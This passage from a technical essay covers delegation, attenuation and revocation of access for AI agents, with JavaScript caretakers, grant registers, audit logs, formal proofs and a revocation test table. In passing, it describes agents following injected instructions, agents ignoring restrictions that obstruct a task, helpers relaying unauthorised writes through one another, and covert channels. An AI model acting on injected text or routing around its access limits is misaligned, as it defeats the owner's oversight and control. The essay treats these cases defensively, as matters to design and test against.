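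Karger complained that such chains were slow, though he thought caching would mostly solve that. He also complained that programmers have to plan for revocation before they hand anything out, and that those who are not security specialists would make subtle mistakes. This second complaint still applies. If the agent's programmer forgets to wrap `report` before passing it on, the program works normally and the mistake shows only when someone needs to cut off one helper.

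An agent can receive access by more than one route, so grants do not always form a tree. If Alice also gives the chart helper a caretaker of its own, the helper keeps that access when the agent cuts off the drafter. In VERA, a system covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent route to it remains valid. This protects useful work from someone else's revocation, but Alice has to find every route before she can be sure that a helper is cut off.

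### Where the caretakers run

The helpers' caretakers run in the agent's runtime, so the helpers lose access if that runtime stops. Miller discusses where to put a caretaker when the grantor, recipient and target are on three different machines. If Alice runs it on her own machine, she can be confident of revoking access, but every call has to pass through that machine. If she runs it on the file's machine, calls take a shorter route, but a network failure could stop her revocation from reaching the gate.

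A lost message is usually safe, because it only prevents something from happening. A lost revocation leaves access open. Miller's remedy is a dead man's switch, a gate that disables its caretaker when it loses contact with the person who controls it:

```js
const gate = {
  enable()  { enabled = true; },
  disable() { enabled = false; },
  lostContact() { enabled = false; }    // called by the network library
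};
```

When the connection returns, Alice can decide whether to enable access again.

### How limits combine

A call has to pass every caretaker in its chain. If the caretakers allow the sets of methods *A*₁, ..., *A*ₙ and end at the times *E*₁, ..., *E*ₙ, the helper at the bottom can use only the methods in

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ ... ∩ *A*ₙ

and only until the earliest of the end times. The helpers therefore get less than their own caretakers seem to offer:

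| Helper | Limits on its own caretaker | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | `read` until 10:10 | `read` until 10:10 |
| Drafter | `read` and `write` until 10:20 | `read` and `write` until 10:20 |
| Chart helper | `read` until 10:25 | `read` until 10:20 |
| Proofreader | `read` and `publish` until 11:00 | `read` until 10:30 |

The agent mistakenly gave the proofreader `publish` and an hour of access, but neither mistake did any harm because the agent's own caretaker refuses `publish` and stops working at 10:30. Limits on the number of uses also combine, but helpers share the agent's count. If Alice allows the agent 50 writes and the agent allows each of two helpers 40, the helpers can make at most 50 between them.

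Systems built on signed documents need an explicit check to get the same result. In *Mandato* (2026), an agent can issue a sub-mandate to another agent only if the sub-mandate covers no more actions than the original, keeps every condition and lasts no longer. The sub-mandate also can't relax human oversight, so an action that needs a person's confirmation can't become automatic further down the chain. The verifier has to check each signature and confirm that each sub-mandate follows these rules.

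*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires the limits to combine when the action happens. Caretakers do this because they check at every call. If Alice gives the agent five-minute leases and her program stops renewing them, all the helpers lose access within five minutes, whatever their own caretakers allow.

Alice and the agent don't have to coordinate their policies. In Miller's example, one program restricts a channel, and a second program that uses the channel adds a revocable wrapper for a component that may have bugs. Each relies on its own wrapper, and the two policies work together even if neither programmer knew about the other's.

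Limits combine this way only within a chain. Separate grants add up instead, and Wyman (2025) objects to this in a mailing-list discussion. If two people each delegate some permissions to Dave without knowing about the other, Dave can combine them to do something that neither intended. A ban on combining grants would prevent this, but it would also stop ordinary work, such as reading one person's figures and writing them into another's report. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a compromise in which a job starts with a fixed set of permissions and adding others takes a deliberate step.

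### Stiegler's aspects of sharing

Marc Stiegler, the programmer whose example Miller used for membranes, listed what people rely on when they share things in everyday life. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) illustrates the list with a story told by Alan Karp, a security researcher. Marc asks Karp to park Marc's car in Karp's garage. Karp can't, so he asks a neighbour to do it and to get the garage key from Karp's son. This sounds normal, but the same story about copying a file between computers sounds ridiculous, because most systems offer no sensible way to do it.

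Stiegler's list had six aspects. Karp added a seventh, revocation, in the 2026 mailing-list discussion *Delegation technologies*. Miller replied that revocation is just attenuation in time. Chris Hibbert, another participant, disagreed because in several capability systems he had used, restricting access was trivial, but revoking it required a different wrapper and extra code to keep the gate separate. Alice's code supports Hibbert on the practical point, because a filter takes one line, but a gate is a second object that somebody has to keep.

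The definitions below follow Bucci and colleagues:

| Aspect | Meaning | Do caretakers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | People can delegate without undue delay | Yes, with one function call |
| Attenuated | They can share part of what they have | Yes, with filters |
| Chained | Recipients can delegate in turn | Yes, by wrapping a wrapper |
| Composable | One request can use grants from different sources | Partly; a folder may not recognise its own file inside a wrapper from another grant |
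| Revocable | The delegator can take access back | Yes, if each recipient has its own caretaker |
| Accountable | Each delegator can name who is responsible for a delegation | Only with a record of who received each caretaker |
| Cross-organisation | Delegation works between organisations that don't trust each other | Partly; the wrapper needs a network protocol and a machine the owner relies on |

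Bucci and colleagues also distinguish delegation from impersonation, such as giving a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The friend can get in, but you can't cancel their access without changing your own code, and the doorman can't tell which of you came. Similarly, if an agent shares one caretaker with all its helpers, nobody can revoke one helper's access without revoking everyone's, or tell which of them used it.

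### Forbidding delegation

Alice might prefer that the agent not delegate at all. SPKI, a standard for certificates that carry permissions, lets the issuer forbid delegation, and *Mandato* can limit how many times a mandate is passed on. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such limits make systems less secure. Suppose a user can query and update a database, and wants to run a program that only needs to query it and that they don't fully trust. If the user can't delegate the query permission alone, they may give the program their own credential, which also allows updates. If they can't share the credential, they can forward the program's requests. In both cases the record no longer shows who was responsible.

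Karp would instead ask people not to delegate and let them give a reason when they do. Most people follow such a policy unless it stops them from doing their job. Prohibiting delegation fails for agents too, because a runtime that can call a tool can also forward calls to it. Asking agents not to delegate is less promising than asking people. Bucci and colleagues expect agents to ignore restrictions that get in the way of a task, and the threat of punishment is unlikely to change that. Alice would do better to make proper delegation the easiest option for the agent's runtime and to record each use.

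### Karger and Herbert's objection

If someone tampers with the report, Alice has to find out who could have done it. Karger and his supervisor, Andrew Herbert, had raised this problem in 1984. They wrote that, after a breach, a security officer must be able to find out "who has access to a compromised object". Karger's 1988 dissertation compares two questions that people ask about access:

- Which objects can a given program use?
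- Which programs can use a given object?

A capability system can easily find out what a program can access by looking at the capabilities it holds, but to find out who can access a particular object, it has to search every program. With access control lists, the second question is easy to answer and the first is hard. Karger argued that people ask who can access an object much more often, and that this is why most commercial systems used access control lists. His own design kept such a list with each object and checked it the first time a program used a capability, so the officer could read the list to see who had access.

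Miller and Shapiro reply that this list fails as soon as Alice uses a caretaker, because it names her program but not the agent or its four helpers. This can happen without anyone being malicious or careless, since Alice hides the agent and helpers from the officer by limiting their access, as she should. Miller and Shapiro point out that other systems have the same problem. On Unix, a program can carry out other programs' requests with its own permissions, and the file's permissions show only the program carrying out the requests.

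This shows that Karger and Herbert's list is inadequate, but the officer still needs an answer. Alice can provide a better one by keeping a register of grants. If her helpers use handles in tool calls, her server can do the delegating too:

```js
const grants = [];    // every grant for the report

function delegate(parent, holder, allowed, minutes) {
  const grant = {
    id: "g" + (grants.length + 1), parent, holder, allowed,
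    end: Date.now() + minutes * 60000, live: true
  };
  grants.push(grant);
  return grant;
}

function check(grant, method) {
  for (let g = grant; g !== null; g = g.parent) {
    if (!g.live) throw new Error(g.id + " revoked");
    if (!(Date.now() < g.end)) throw new Error(g.id + " expired");
    if (!g.allowed.includes(method))
      throw new Error(g.id + " does not allow " + method);
  }
}

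function whoCan(method) {
  return grants.filter(grant => {
    try { check(grant, method); return true; }
    catch { return false; }
  }).map(grant => grant.holder);
}
```

The loop in `check` starts at a helper's grant and follows the parents up to Alice's, whose parent is `null`. It therefore applies the same limits as a chain of caretakers. At 10:11, `whoCan("write")` returns the agent and the drafter. Alice can also switch off the drafter herself by setting `live` to false in its grant, which she couldn't do when only the agent had the drafter's gate.

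The server has to take `parent` from the handle the agent is using. If the agent could choose any parent, the proofreader could create a grant under the drafter's grant and start writing. The register lists only the grants that agents asked the server to create, so if the drafter gives its own handle to another program that can use the same session, that program's calls appear under the drafter's name.

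### Horton: attaching a name to each request

The `holder` field records only what the delegating agent claims. Miller, Donnelley and Karp presented a stronger design, a protocol called Horton, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007). They accepted as still unanswered the criticism that a capability works for anyone who holds it, so the system can't record whom to blame. Access control lists do record this, which lets the owner of a wiki, for example, undo a vandal's edits and suspend the vandal's access. Horton adds this ability to a capability system without changing the objects that use it.

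Horton puts two intermediaries on every connection between parties. A proxy on the caller's side logs who is responsible for providing the service. A stub on the receiver's side logs who is responsible for making the request. When the agent passes the report to the drafter, Horton works as follows:

1. The agent's proxy asks the agent's stub in Alice's program to create access for the drafter.
2. Alice's program makes a new stub labelled with the drafter's identity. It can log that the agent introduced the drafter.
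3. Alice's program packages the new stub so that only the drafter can open it, and returns the package to the agent.
4. The agent sends the package to the drafter.
5. The drafter opens it and makes a proxy labelled with Alice's identity.

The drafter's calls then arrive at its own stub, so Alice can blame the drafter for them. She can also shut off that stub while leaving the agent's stub working.

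The packaging prevents two kinds of fraud by the agent. If the agent received the drafter's stub unwrapped, it could make calls that Alice would blame on the drafter. Sealing the stub for the drafter prevents this, but the agent could still make its own package and pretend that it came from Alice. The drafter would then blame Alice for the agent's bad service. To prevent this, the package contains a function instead of the stub. The drafter gives this function a sealed box that only Alice's program can open, and Alice's program uses its contents to deliver the stub, so the exchange works only if both take part.

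Horton alone doesn't give Alice the tree of caretakers, because in the published code the drafter's stub leads directly to the target. Shutting off the agent's stub leaves the drafter connected, and the agent's limits don't apply to the drafter. Alice would need to record who introduced whom and apply the parent's limits, as her register does. In the 2026 discussion, Miller still prefers selective revocation, which can leave the drafter connected. His colleague Kris Kowal emphasises cutting off everything downstream, which Miller concedes may be simpler for users to understand. If an agent may be following injected instructions, Alice should by default cut off the agent and everything downstream, since its helpers may have received the same instructions.

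A name on a stub doesn't establish who is responsible. Alice should blame the drafter instead of the agent only if she knows they are independent, because the agent could have invented the drafter. Helpers that the agent started are not independent of it. Bucci and colleagues go further and argue that an agent that exists for only seconds can never be responsible. They would instead hold responsible the person who gave it the task or the provider of the model or tools, though they admit that blaming someone who wrote an innocent prompt seems unfair. Alice's log should therefore let her trace an agent's actions to a person or company.

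### What to write in the log

The register shows who has access now, but an investigation usually starts later. Alice's server should write one entry for each of four events:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Grant | The grant's number and parent, who gave it to whom, the object, the methods and the end time |
| Call | The time, the grant, the method, a fingerprint of the arguments and the outcome |
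| Refusal | The same details, with the reason and the grant in the chain that caused it |
| Revocation | The time, the grant, who revoked it and why |

Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO writes a similar record for every decision, including the task and its current phase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that entries for calls between agents also carry an identifier for the whole job and one for the step that made the call. Alice would need both if her agents worked on several jobs at once. For the report, her log might contain:

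```
10:00:00  grant   g1  alice to agent         read, write    until 10:30
10:00:00  grant   g2  agent to checker       read           until 10:10  under g1
10:00:00  grant   g3  agent to drafter       read, write    until 10:20  under g1
10:00:00  grant   g4  agent to proofreader   read, publish  until 11:00  under g1
10:10:00  grant   g5  drafter to charts      read           until 10:25  under g3
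10:11:20  call    g3  write, text 7be1       done
10:11:42  refuse  g4  publish                g1 does not allow publish
10:12:00  revoke  g3  by alice               strange text in report
10:12:03  refuse  g5  read                   g3 revoked
```

Alice can work out who had access at any moment by replaying the grants and revocations up to that point. The strange text went in at 10:11:20 under g3, the drafter's grant, and the drafter got its access from the agent. The proofreader's refused attempt to publish at 10:11:42 is also worth investigating, because its job doesn't require publishing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a helper that should only analyse a document tries to write to the user's mailbox. The record shows the chain of delegation, the limits at each step and the refused call.

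Many logs lack this chain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one that records a call by agent B but not that agent A had given B the task. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, this can happen when a lead agent gives a helper only part of the user's request, and the helper calls a tool with a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. Summaries lose the same information. *SARC* points out that a report that "the agent decided" something doesn't show which agent decided or on whose authority.

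Alice's server has to write the log itself, since an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. It should write the entry for a call before forwarding it and add the outcome afterwards, so that if the server crashes in between, the log still shows a call that may have gone through. The server can delete a revoked grant from its register once the grant's end time has passed, because it would refuse an expired grant anyway. It should keep the log entries for as long as Alice might need to investigate.

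### Relayed requests and logged secrets

The log records who made the call, but the caller may have been acting for someone else. After the server refuses the proofreader's attempt to publish, the proofreader could ask the drafter to add a sentence to the report. If the drafter does so, the log shows an ordinary write under g3. The proofreader had no permission to write to the report, but it had authority to do so through the drafter. No wrapper can prevent this as long as the two can talk, because the drafter is allowed to write any text.

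*Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility. Alice's log would appear to score 100%, since every call has a grant and every grant leads back to her, but the proofreader would be missing from the chain. To find it, she would also have to keep the messages between her agents. Under Horton's rules the drafter is responsible for requests it relays, which gives a person good reason to be careful, but not an agent that has mistaken an injected instruction for part of its job. Alice should treat the name in the log as a starting point and read what the drafter had received before 10:11:20.

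A log that includes arguments can also leak them. If the drafter writes salaries into the report and the log keeps the full text, anyone who can read the log can read the salaries, even after Alice has deleted them from the report. The sample log stores only a fingerprint of the text, which is enough to confirm which version of the report the drafter wrote. To see what changed, Alice needs the file's earlier versions, kept under the same protection as the file. An ordinary fingerprint doesn't hide short values such as a salary or an account number, because someone can compute the fingerprint of every possible value and look for a match. HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, prevents this if Alice keeps the key secret.

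The log should identify grants by number and leave out the handles, which might still work for someone who copied them. Alice should also be careful about asking a model to search the log, because the model may follow instructions that an attacker got into a logged argument or error message.

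## Checking that a grant really ends

Alice's log shows that the server refused the chart helper's call after she revoked the drafter's grant, but not whether some other call would have succeeded. Tests on the system Alice uses cover only the calls she thinks to try, while a mathematical proof can cover every call an agent could make, but only in a simplified model of the system.

### Values that are safe to hand out

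Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, present OCPL, a set of logical rules for proving facts about programs that share objects with untrusted code. Their first example is a read-only wrapper, which looks like this in JavaScript:

```js
const readonly = ref => () => ref.value;

function useTwo() {
  const r = { value: 2 };
  const read = readonly(r);
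  const use = () => { assert(r.value === 2); };
  return [use, read];
}
```

The owner keeps `r` private and relies on it always holding 2, as the assertion in `use` states. The owner then gives both functions to untrusted code, which may call them in any order and any number of times.

The proof rests on the idea of a "low" value, one that is safe to hand to untrusted code because nobody can extract a private location from it:

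- Plain data, such as a number, is low.
- A pair is low if both of its parts are.
- A storage location is low if the owner has chosen to share it, in which case everything stored there must be low too.
- A function is low if calling it with low values never breaks an assertion and never returns anything but low values.

For `useTwo`, the argument goes as follows:

1. Only `read` and `use` can reach `r`, and neither changes it, so it always holds 2.
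2. The number 2 is plain data, so reading `r` always gives a low value.
3. Under OCPL's rule for `readonly`, a wrapper is low if reading the location behind it always gives a low value. So `read` is low.
4. The assertion in `use` always holds and the function returns nothing, so `use` is low.
5. Both parts of the pair are low, so `useTwo` returns a low value.

A general theorem called robust safety completes the proof. If a program returns only low values, no untrusted code can make the program's assertions fail. The untrusted code can run several threads and be full of errors, but it must not contain assertions or start with a reference to a private location.

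The condition in step 3 rules out the leak described earlier, in which a read-only wrapper returns an object that the caller can change. The theorem protects only the owner's invariants, so untrusted code that can't change the 2 can still read it and pass it to anyone.

### What the proofs cover for caretakers and membranes

Swasey and colleagues verify a caretaker much like Alice's, with a flag and a reversible gate. Their language allows concurrent threads, so the caretaker holds one lock during both the check and the forwarded call, and the gate must take the same lock to change the flag. A revocation therefore can't come between the check and the call, which rules out the race that Stefan and Mitchell reproduced.

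The owner picks a condition that must hold whenever access is on. In the paper's example, a stored number must be even. The owner switches the caretaker off, changes the number to 1 and then to 0, and switches the caretaker on again, so untrusted code can never read the 1. Once `disable` has returned, only the owner can use the target, and she can change it freely until she restores access.

In exchange, the owner must prove that the condition holds before she switches access on, and that every wrapped function preserves it and returns only low values. A caretaker that forwarded `parent` would fail the last requirement because `parent` returns the bare folder.

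The proof doesn't guarantee that `disable` ever returns, because `disable` has to wait for any call in progress, and a call that never finishes holds the lock forever. If Alice uses a lock like this, she should run long jobs outside it.

Swasey and colleagues prove that everything their membrane lets out is low, however deeply the functions and pairs are nested, assuming that the code for replacing individual locations works correctly in both directions. The proof shows that nothing unwrapped gets out, but it doesn't show that access ends, because their membrane has no gate. It also doesn't show that an object gets the same wrapper each time it crosses. Alice's revocable membrane relies on both the caretaker's property and the membrane's, and Swasey and colleagues don't prove the two in combination.

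The proof checker Coq accepted all of these proofs. They concern a small language with functions, storage and threads, so they support the design of Alice's code but don't verify her JavaScript.

### Why the map of references is not enough

A year earlier, Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens had asked in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* what a language must guarantee for wrappers to work at all. Most earlier research relied on rules about how references spread, such as Miller's "only connectivity begets connectivity". The paper shows that these rules are too weak, because a language could obey all of them and still include an operation, here called `deepInspect`, that lists the references inside any object. An agent could apply `deepInspect` to a caretaker and get the file.

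Devriese's (2016) mailing-list summary of *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* gives three requirements. Private state must stay private, programs must affect the outside world only through capabilities, and there must be no global state that any code can change. Ordinary JavaScript meets only the first, because any code can call `fetch` or replace a built-in function. Alice's wrappers therefore need a sandbox that enforces the other two.

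One of Devriese and colleagues' examples resembles the folder grant. A web page gives an advertisement a wrapped reference to the part of the page that contains it. Each wrapper stores how many levels its element lies below the top of that part. Moving to a child adds one, moving to a parent subtracts one, and the wrapper blocks `parent` at zero. The advertisement can move freely within its part but can't go above it. Alice could use the same method to let an agent call `parent` inside a subfolder.

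One proof shows that a setting at the top of a web page is still 42 after an advertisement's start-up code finishes. It assumes that the page's own methods behave properly and that the advertisement starts with no other references. It does not guarantee that the code will finish.

In another example, one untrusted program can only add items to a shared stack and a second can only remove them. This works only because the stack accepts nothing but plain data. Otherwise the first program could put its own `push` function on the stack, and the second could remove it and use it to add items. Alice should apply the same rule to any store that two of her agents share.

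These are proofs on paper about three particular programs, none of which revokes anything. OCPL is more general because its rules describe the patterns themselves, so a programmer can verify a caretaker once and reuse the result in many programs.

### What model checkers cover

Model checkers are good at finding races, but they can handle only small systems. Murray's model of a revocable membrane had six objects: Alice, Bob, Carol, the membrane, the flag and the revoker. Stefan and Mitchell allowed between two and four messages on the network at once. Neither model allowed new objects to be created. In Murray's, a single membrane object stood for all the wrappers that a real membrane would create.

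Murray points out that his model can also miss faults caused by recursive calls, where a program calls an object again before the first call has finished. Programmers had already found such a fault in real code for another capability pattern. Alice's membrane allows these calls because the agent's listener runs during `write` and can call the file again.

A failed check is often more useful than a successful one because it produces the exact steps of an attack, which a programmer can try on the real system. A successful check covers only the arrangement in the model, whereas robust safety covers any untrusted program of any size.

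### A proof of revocation across services

None of this work covers grants that leave behind queued messages and reservations on other services. Zhu and Wang address this case with "fences", which make each service reject effects from an ended grant. They prove that, if their conditions hold and the system certifies that a grant has ended, no service will accept another effect that depends on it.

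The conditions for checking that a grant has really ended are hard to meet. All new access must come from an issuer that checks whether the grant is still live. The list of services must be complete, and each service must be able to refuse an effect just before it happens and to list what it accepted before its fence was in place. Every message between services must have a record showing that it was sent and what happened to it.

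The last condition accounts for messages in transit. The first service can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the second that it has received nothing, while a message is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent with exactly one acceptance, refusal or expiry.

Their system gives one of three answers: the grant has ended, it has not, or the evidence is insufficient. If evidence is missing, waiting longer never changes the answer to "ended". A service that offers no way to query it, block it or get a final receipt can never count as finished, so Alice can't certify that a grant has ended if it reached such a service.

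### Where the proofs stop

**Flaws in the language runtime.** Every proof about a language assumes that its runtime has no bugs. If a bug in a JavaScript engine lets code read arbitrary memory, the agent can find the file no matter how good the caretaker is. *Cerisier* (2026) deals with processors that enforce capabilities in hardware. It builds on a machine-checked theorem that arbitrary machine code can't exceed the authority of the capabilities available to it. This proof doesn't rely on a language runtime, but it still depends on the real processor matching the model.

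**Routes around the wrapper.** Santos-Grueiro's guarantees for PORTICO assume that there are no routes around the wrapper and that PORTICO's catalogue correctly describes what each tool does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests using a model checker to confirm that no tool call avoids the checks. The checker would run on a simplified description of the system, so it would miss any tool left out of that description.

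**Wrong policies.** According to the same survey, a program can verify that a credential expires, but it can't fully verify that the expiry time suits the task or that the grant reflects what the person wanted. Even a perfect proof that Alice's caretaker works correctly wouldn't show that the agent should have had `write`.

**Covert channels.** Two programs can communicate without exchanging messages, for example if one keeps the processor busy and the other measures the delay. A program that can read the report could send its text this way to an agent that has lost access. PORTICO's guarantees don't cover covert channels, and robust safety doesn't either, because it protects invariants rather than secrets.

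### An acceptance test for the folder grant

Alice can look for many of these faults by playing the agent herself. Before revoking access, she collects every reference she can get through the membrane and saves it. Suppose that when `open` can't find a file, it throws an error with a method `source()` that returns the folder it searched:

```js
const file = folder.open("report");         // Alice's own reference

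// What an agent could save:
const report = wrapper.open("report");
const write = report.write;                 // the method by itself
const parent = report.parent();
let leaked;
try { wrapper.open("missing"); }
catch (error) { leaked = error.source(); }

const attempts = {
  file:   text => report.write(text),
  method: text => write(text),
  parent: text => parent.open("report").write(text),
  error:  text => leaked.open("report").write(text)
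};

function run(label) {
  for (const [name, attempt] of Object.entries(attempts)) {
    const text = label + " " + name;
    try { attempt(text); } catch {}
    console.log(text, file.read() === text ? "CHANGED" : "no effect");
  }
}

run("before");      // all four should change the report
gate.disable();
run("after");       // none of them should
```

Without the first run, the test could pass just because a method name was misspelled, since that call would have no effect either. The test compares the report's text instead of looking for an error because a call can change a file and then throw.

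The two-table membrane from earlier fails this test. It doesn't wrap thrown errors, so `leaked` is the bare folder and the last attempt still changes the report. Replacing the line that forwards the call fixes this:

```js
let result;
try { result = value[method](...passed); }
catch (error) { throw pass(error, from, to); }
return pass(result, from, to);
```

This membrane forwards only method calls, so the agent can no longer read a wrapped error's `message` property. Alice can give her errors a method that returns the text.

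The full test also covers the tool server, the publishing service and the helpers. Alice prepares each action while the grant is live, revokes the grant, and then carries out the action:

| Action after revocation | Required result | Fault that a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a file the agent had already opened | The file doesn't change | The membrane returned the file unwrapped, or it checks the flag only when the agent looks up a method |
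| Call `parent`, and use a folder that `parent` returned earlier | Both calls fail | The wrapper covers the first object but not the objects reached through it |
| Edit the report as Alice, to fire the agent's stored callback | Her edit succeeds and the callback doesn't run | If the callback runs, the membrane doesn't wrap arguments; if her edit fails, the file doesn't handle errors from listeners |
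| Use an object taken from an error | The call fails | The membrane doesn't wrap thrown errors |
| Replay an old handle, before and after creating a new grant for the same folder | The server refuses it both times | The server finds the file without checking the grant, or it reuses handles |
| Let a pending `publish` continue | The report stays unpublished | The service checks the approval before the commit point instead of at it |
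| Ask a helper agent to write | The write fails | The helper has the bare file or a separate grant, or the server doesn't check parent grants |
| Restart the server and use an old handle | The server refuses it | The server saved the handles but not the revocation |
| Open the folder with another tool, such as a shell | The tool can't open it | A second route avoids the wrapper |

If the grant never allowed `parent`, that call should fail before revocation too. Alice should also check that her own references and other agents' grants still work, because a gate that cuts off everyone would pass every row of the table.

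The race in `publish` will rarely occur by chance. Zhu and Wang control the order of events in their tests. The worker reports that its effect is ready, the owner cancels, the worker acknowledges the cancellation, and only then the effect arrives. Alice can likewise pause the publishing program just before its final transaction, revoke the approval and let the program continue.

Some tools give the tester no way to check whether an action took effect. If a mail service accepts a message but doesn't show whether it was sent, she should record the result as unknown, not as a pass.

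### What a passing test is worth

A pass shows that the mechanism worked in that case. It doesn't show how often the mechanism fails. Suppose each run has the same independent chance *p* of failing. The chance that *n* runs all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A mechanism that fails one time in ten would pass ten runs in a row 35% of the time. After *n* passes and no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

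1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. For ten runs this is 26%, so PORTICO's ten refusals in ten runs would leave a wide range open even if they were a random sample. Alice would need about 300 passes to bring the figure down to 1%.

Even this calculation doesn't apply to scripted tests, because they aren't a random sample. If the code always does the same thing with the same input, running a test a thousand times shows no more than running it once. An attacker will also look for cases the tests left out rather than choose calls at random. So testing a new kind of action, such as taking an object from an error, is more useful than repeating an old one another hundred times.

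Zhu and Wang's system gave the expected result in all 17 of their test cases, which included a restart and a second process working from out-of-date records. But the tests used no outside services, and Zhu and Wang make no claim about how real services would behave.

They also tested their checker, a separate program that inspects the records of each run, by altering the records in 44 ways that should have made them invalid. The checker rejected all 44. Alice can check her own test more simply by breaking the membrane on purpose. If she removes the code that wraps results and the `parent` row still passes, the test is faulty. She should run the whole table again whenever she gives the agent a new tool, because the tool may open a second route to the folder even though the membrane's code hasn't changed.
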